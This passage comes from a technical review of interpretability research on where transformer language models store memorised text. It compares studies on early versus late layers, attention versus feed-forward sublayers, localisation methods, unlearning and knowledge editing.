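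They suggest that a small circuit triggers recall of a text that the network stores in a more spread-out form. This would explain why they could disrupt recall easily, while Stoehr and colleagues found memorised paragraphs harder to alter than other text. However, the trigger circuits performed poorly when the activity outside them was replaced with zeros or averages instead of activity from a matched prompt. The Wikipedia extracts are also mostly short biographies that follow templates, so the circuits may partly control which template the model uses.

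The paper supports a distinction between starting and continuing a passage. It doesn't report which layers the connections belong to, so it doesn't support the idea that early layers start a passage and late layers continue it.

### Guessed and recalled passages

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, propose that the disagreement might instead come from mixing different kinds of passage. They trained image-recognition networks on the attention weights of Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, treating each layer's weights as a grid that shows which tokens attend to which. If two kinds of passage rely on different attention patterns, such a network should be able to tell them apart.

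They tested 54 ways of sorting passages. A four-way classification from earlier research, which sorts passages into recited, recollected, reconstructed and not memorised, did badly, scoring 64.7% on its hardest class. The best system scored at least 89% on each of its three classes: passages that the model has not memorised; "guessed" passages, where the prompt largely determines the continuation; and "recalled" passages, which are all the other memorised ones. A list that repeats the same phrase with small changes would count as guessed.

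The team then examined which parts of the grids the networks had used. Attention in the lower layers distinguished guessed passages, and attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers distinguished recalled ones. Dentan and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier studies, because the early head that Stoehr and colleagues found helps mainly with guessed passages, while Menta and colleagues disrupted true recall.

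Eichin and colleagues report findings that don't fit neatly with this. They removed code and passages with internal repetition, which should have excluded many guessed passages, but lower layers still dominated the learning of those that remained. An early head was also still essential in the smaller models. Dentan and colleagues define guessed passages broadly, so some may have passed the filter, but the remaining set would have to contain a great many of them to explain the result.

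Attention weights can also distinguish a kind of passage without showing what the model needs to produce it. Upper-layer attention might look different for recalled text because the model has already retrieved the next word. Dentan and colleagues did not test this by altering the language models. Their method uses only attention weights, so it can't detect differences in feed-forward sublayers.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether recollection is a separate kind of memory. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for passages with few copies, but Eichin and colleagues found that these passages behave differently during training. Both could be right, because other text may overwrite a frequently repeated passage more than a rare one, even if the model retrieves both the same way once it has learned them.

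### Do the findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different models. The studies in which a single early head stood out used models with no more than 1 billion parameters. Menta and colleagues' smallest model has 1.3 billion, and Dentan and colleagues' has 2.8 billion. None of these studies bypassed late attention in a model where removing one early head erases recall, so we don't know whether the two effects occur in the same model.

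A long memorised passage could depend on both early and late layers. Early layers may combine the recent words into a cue, and later layers may turn that cue into a sufficiently confident prediction. The idiom experiment gives a reason to expect this, because disabling later feed-forward neurons lowered the right word's probability but rarely changed the prediction. Over 32 or 50 tokens, though, such drops are likely to make another word more probable than the right one at some point, and the passage then counts as lost. Disabling later neurons could therefore disrupt long passages while barely affecting idioms, even if the model recalls both in the same way.

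However, the model runs every new token through all its layers, so early layers help produce the whole passage as well as start it. Two experiments could separate these steps. Experimenters could remove the early head only after the intact model had produced the first ten tokens of a passage. If the model carried on correctly, the head would matter mainly for starting. They could also bypass late attention but correct each wrong token as it appeared. If the model made an occasional mistake and then returned to the memorised text, late attention would be helping it choose the right word reliably, and the link between the cue and the passage would still be intact.

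## Does the evidence show where memorised text is stored?

GPT-2 medium needs its first feed-forward sublayer to complete idioms, but this does not show that the sublayer stores them. A model can need a sublayer to recall text that is stored in another part of the network.

An imaginary two-layer model shows how a layer can be needed to recall memorised text without storing it. Layer 1 turns the words of a prompt into a code number, so "crying over spilt" becomes 417 and "make a mountain out of a" becomes 902. Layer 2 has a table with "milk" at 417 and "molehill" at 902. Removing either layer makes the model fail, as with the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, but only layer 2 contains the endings.

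Whether layer 1 holds any of the memory depends on how it computes the codes. If it applies a fixed rule to any string of words, including strings the model has never seen, it stores nothing about these idioms. Engram uses roughly this kind of rule to find rows in its lookup table. But layer 1 may instead have learned to recognise "crying over spilt" specifically. In that case, layer 1 holds one half of the association and layer 2 holds the other, so the model doesn't store the idiom in a single place.

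### Moving a memory or removing one

A more informative test is to copy weights from one model to another. Suppose two copies of the imaginary model have learned different idioms. If copying layer 2 from the first model into the second lets the second complete the first model's idioms, the information must have come with the copied weights.

A failed transfer would be harder to interpret. The copied table would still have "milk" at 417, but the second model's layer 1 might turn "crying over spilt" into 88, where the table has no entry.

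An experimenter can also remove weights and check what else the model loses. If disabling a few neurons stops the model from predicting "milk" at the end of one idiom, but doesn't affect its prediction of "molehill" in another or its handling of ordinary text, those neurons must do something specific to the first idiom. Haviv and colleagues chose neurons separately for each idiom, but don't report whether disabling one idiom's neurons affected the others.

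Even a selective effect isn't conclusive. A neuron that recognises the rare word "spilt" may matter for only one idiom in the dataset without containing any link to "milk". Testing the model on other sentences with "spilt" would help rule this out.

### Old feed-forward weights, new attention weights

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy moved weights between two stages of the same model's training. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Each bit is an independent coin toss, so a model can average more than 50% accuracy only by memorising the sequences. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 steps. By the end, the models had learned the new set and forgotten the old one.

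The team then built a hybrid from two saved versions of a one-layer model, combining the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch. Without further training, the hybrid predicted the old sequences with above-chance accuracy. The final model did not, although it had the same attention weights, so the old feed-forward weights must have supplied information that the final model had lost.

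Other measurements suggest that attention supplies something like the code number in the imaginary model. The team showed the models 1,000 new sequences and trained a simple classifier to identify each sequence from a model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy passed 80% early in training when it used the attention sublayer's output, but stayed well below 50% when it used the feed-forward output. Attention had therefore learned a way of describing sequences that also worked for new ones. Each attention head mostly read the same fixed positions wherever the model was in the sequence, so the feed-forward sublayer received much the same description throughout.

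In another experiment, the team froze the attention weights at various points in training and trained only the feed-forward weights on new sequences. The models learned these better when the classifier could identify sequences more easily from the attention output. This fits the idea that attention prepares the input and the feed-forward sublayers store the associations.

The hybrid result doesn't rule out that attention stored part of the memory. The final attention weights had developed from the old ones, so they could have kept some information about the old sequences. That information can't have been enough for recall, because the final model had forgotten the sequences, but the hybrid might still have used it. A reverse swap, combining old attention weights with new feed-forward weights, would help to measure this, but the paper doesn't describe one. The paper also reports only that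 the hybrid's accuracy was above chance. If it was far below the original model's accuracy, either attention held part of the memory or the new attention weights no longer matched the old feed-forward weights.

Making the feed-forward part wider than the residual stream improved the models only slightly. If that part stores the sequences, one might expect extra width to help more. The team's explanation is that attention passes on a limited amount of information, so beyond a certain width the feed-forward part no longer limits the model's performance.

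The result is evidence about which type of sublayer stores text, and it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that Pythia can learn most of a repeated passage with its attention weights frozen. It can't show whether early layers store more than late ones, because the model has only one layer. Random bits also differ from language, where a model can often predict the next word without having memorised the text. The weights that store an idiom may therefore also help make many ordinary predictions.

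### Finding a memory whose location is known

Researchers have several methods for finding the neurons responsible for a memorised text, but they usually can't check the results because nobody knows where the text is stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward output vectors across the network and trained only those vectors until the model had learned the sentence.

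They then applied five localisation methods to see how many of the chosen neurons each could find. The table gives the percentage found when the team had trained 0.1% of the neurons and each method could select 0.5%:

| Method | How it ranks neurons | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learns which few neurons the model needs for the sentence, with each one almost fully on or off | 93.7 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
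| Slimming | Does the same but allows neurons to be partly on | 94.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| Zero-out | Disables each neuron in turn and measures the damage | 90.9 | 31.9 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as activations rise from zero to their normal values | 84.8 | 29.7 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| Activations | Measures the average length of each sub-update | 51.5 | 30.6 | 52.5 | 59.5 |
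| Random choice | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All the methods did far better than chance. However, they could select five times as many neurons as the team had trained, so even when a method found 93.7% of the trained neurons, fewer than one in five of the neurons it selected was correct.

The "activations" method uses the same measure that Haviv and colleagues used to pick the ten "dominant" sub-updates for each idiom. It did much worse in a harder version of the test, where the team trained 1% of the neurons and each method could select only 1%. It found between 2% and 8% of the trained neurons, depending on the model, while Hard Concrete found 30% to 50%. The neurons with the largest sub-updates are therefore often not the ones that hold a text. This is another reason not to infer that an idiom is spread over thousands of neurons just because the model can complete it without the ten largest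 sub-updates.

In a second test, Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorised during their original training. There were 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, software licences and the digits of pi. They used each method to find the neurons for one passage, knocked out 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first, and measured the effect on that passage and on all the others.

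Knocking out the neurons picked by Hard Concrete lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy by 57 percentage points on the target passage and by 5 points on the others. In Pythia 6.9B, the drops were 58 and 15 points. Knocking out the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The knockouts were therefore fairly selective, which the idiom experiment did not show for its own. But they never removed one passage without affecting others. The neurons for one mailing address also mattered for other addresses, and those for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way.

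Chang and colleagues point out that this could mean that the method is imprecise or that the model uses shared neurons for related texts. They also found web pages that collect famous quotations from different works, so GPT-2 XL may have learned some of these passages together.

### Suppressing a text without reaching its weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea of a known location on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the weights in most of the network, including both attention and feed-forward sublayers. Training on a text about someone could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they mixed in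 ordinary text during this training, which could change all the weights.

They then tested three unlearning methods, which are supposed to remove chosen information from a trained model. For each method, they measured how well its changes picked out the weights that held the information. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

None of the three methods did much better than chance at finding email addresses in the smaller model. The highest score was 0.515, for SimNPO, which trains the model not to give the unwanted answers. Yet SimNPO was the best of the three at suppressing those answers. It did almost as well as a comparison method, scoring 0.915, for which the team had specified the weights to change. So a method can suppress a text almost completely while making most of its changes elsewhere in the network.

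Suppressed information can also return. After the team briefly trained the altered models to answer questions about other people, the models again produced some of the email addresses that the three methods had suppressed. The informed method let the fewest return, although SimNPO did equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that altered prompts could recover much of the text that fine-tuning had seemed to erase from GPT-Neo 125M.

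The test is demanding because it scatters the information over individual weights at random, while ordinary training may arrange it more tidily. One of the three methods edits only early and middle feed-forward sublayers, so it could not reach most of the weights that held the information. But the scores did not improve when the team counted only the weights that such methods could edit.

Boglioni and colleagues also explain why researchers can't validate one localisation method just by comparing it with another. Both methods could select the same wrong neurons.

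### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Some researchers test a claim about where a model stores information by changing the weights there and checking whether the model's answer changes. This assumes that changing weights elsewhere would work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model.

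Hase et al. (2023) first used causal tracing on each fact, restoring the feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward matrix in a chosen layer, to give the model a false belief, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing links to that layer.

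Tracing results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, which is usually the one edited with ROME, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason tracing explained so little is that ROME's success rate left little variation to explain. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But this can't be the whole reason. The team repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

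Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in others. In their view, many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. They found this puzzling because earlier work had shown that changing the order of a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that each layer needs a particular kind of input. This is less puzzling given a later finding by Lad and colleagues that GPT-2 and Pythia models tolerate a swap between neighbouring middle layers quite well.

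In the experiments with chosen locations, the models could learn texts in randomly selected weights, which also supports the idea that many places can store the same information.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing identifies which internal states carry the information while the model processes a prompt, not which weights are best to edit, so these results do not make it wrong. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which similarly found that successful unlearning did not depend on changing the weights that localisation methods had selected.

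Chang and colleagues point out that an edit can change the weights in any direction, so it can work by overriding a memory stored elsewhere. Knockouts are less open to this objection because they only remove the disabled neurons' contributions. If a knockout selectively stops the model from reproducing one passage, the model must have been using those neurons for that passage, though they may have helped to recognise it without storing the words that follow.

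### Is memorised text spread over many layers?

Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They found that memorised examples often depended on several layers, which contradicted earlier claims that particular layers are responsible. Within those layers, only a few neurons seemed to matter, so a memory can be concentrated in a small number of neurons without being confined to one layer.

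In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), Dankers and Titov fine-tuned pretrained language models on 12 classification tasks and found that memorisation was gradual rather than confined to particular layers, according to a talk abstract on the University of Cambridge website.

*Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, a doctoral thesis by Dankers (2025), explains the general approach to locating memorisation. The experimenter trains a model on some examples with the wrong label, such as "I love that you found a new job" labelled as negative. A model that has learned what the words mean can only give the wrong label if it has memorised the example. The experiments include swapping and retraining layers, comparing gradients, and testing what simple classifiers can predict from each layer's activity. Dankers concludes that memorisation takes place over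 a range of layers and is closely linked to the model's ability to generalise.

Learning a wrong label is quite different from learning an idiom such as "crying over spilt milk". With a wrong label, the model has to override a general rule that it has also learned, and its answer is one of a few categories rather than a word from a large vocabulary. These results therefore make it less likely that all memories are in one place, but they don't show how an idiom is stored.

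The thesis also covers idioms, though in translation. For example, a model translating "My grandfather has kicked the bucket" into Dutch should write that he has died. Dankers examined the role of attention and how the hidden states changed from layer to layer. The models often translated idioms word for word, so in those cases they had not memorised the meaning well enough to use it.

The most relevant evidence on word-for-word recall comes from Chang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers (counted from 1). For each passage, they used integrated gradients to choose about 300 neurons to disable, either from all the layers except the first, with about six in each, or from a single layer. Disabling neurons across many layers damaged recall of the target passage more than disabling the same number in any single layer except layer 1.

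Disabling 300 neurons in layer 1 did even more damage, but it also badly affected the other memorised passages. The team had left this layer out of their main knockout test for that reason, and the result fits the other evidence that models need the layer for any text.

A passage whose recall depends on 47 layers may not be stored in all of them. The model might recognise the passage in some layers, retrieve the next word in others and raise that word's probability in others still. Disabling a few neurons at every stage would then do more damage than disabling many at one stage, even if a single layer held the link between the passage and its next word. "Distributed" can mean that many layers each hold part of the text, or that recall has many stages and only some of them involve stored text. Experiments that measure only the damage from disabling neurons can't distinguish the two.

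Memorisation can also be distributed unevenly. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers of Pythia contributed most, but they say that their results still agree with the distributed view, for which they cite Maini and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Dankers.

### Choosing the location in advance

If a memory is hard to find after training, developers could decide beforehand where it should go. Maini and colleagues did this with example-tied dropout, which directs the memorisation of training examples to a chosen set of neurons. The developer can remove those neurons after training. Boglioni and colleagues recommend something similar for sensitive data, because the model may otherwise spread it over the whole network. In their informed method, where the location was known, a simple unlearning procedure removed most of the chosen information and left the other invented people's details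 largely intact.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* compared ways of removing unwanted memorised material, including the methods of Maini's and Chang's teams. Most of the earlier methods traded speed against effectiveness. A new method called Balanced Subnet did best on several measures.

When developers choose the location in advance, the result shows that a model can store memorised text there, but not where the text would be stored otherwise. The same applies to Engram, which gives a model a separate table to fill.

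An experimenter could test where an ordinary language model stores a passage by copying feed-forward weights, first one layer at a time and then in groups, from a model that has memorised the passage into one that hasn't. Huang and colleagues' paired copies of Pythia 160M would be suitable because they share most of their training, so weights from one should still work fairly well in the other. If copying layers 1 to 3 (of 12, counted from 0) transferred most of the passage while copying layers 4 to 11 transferred almost none of it, that would be good evidence that the early layers store it. If the experimenter could transfer the passage only by copying nearly every layer, it would have to be spread across the network.
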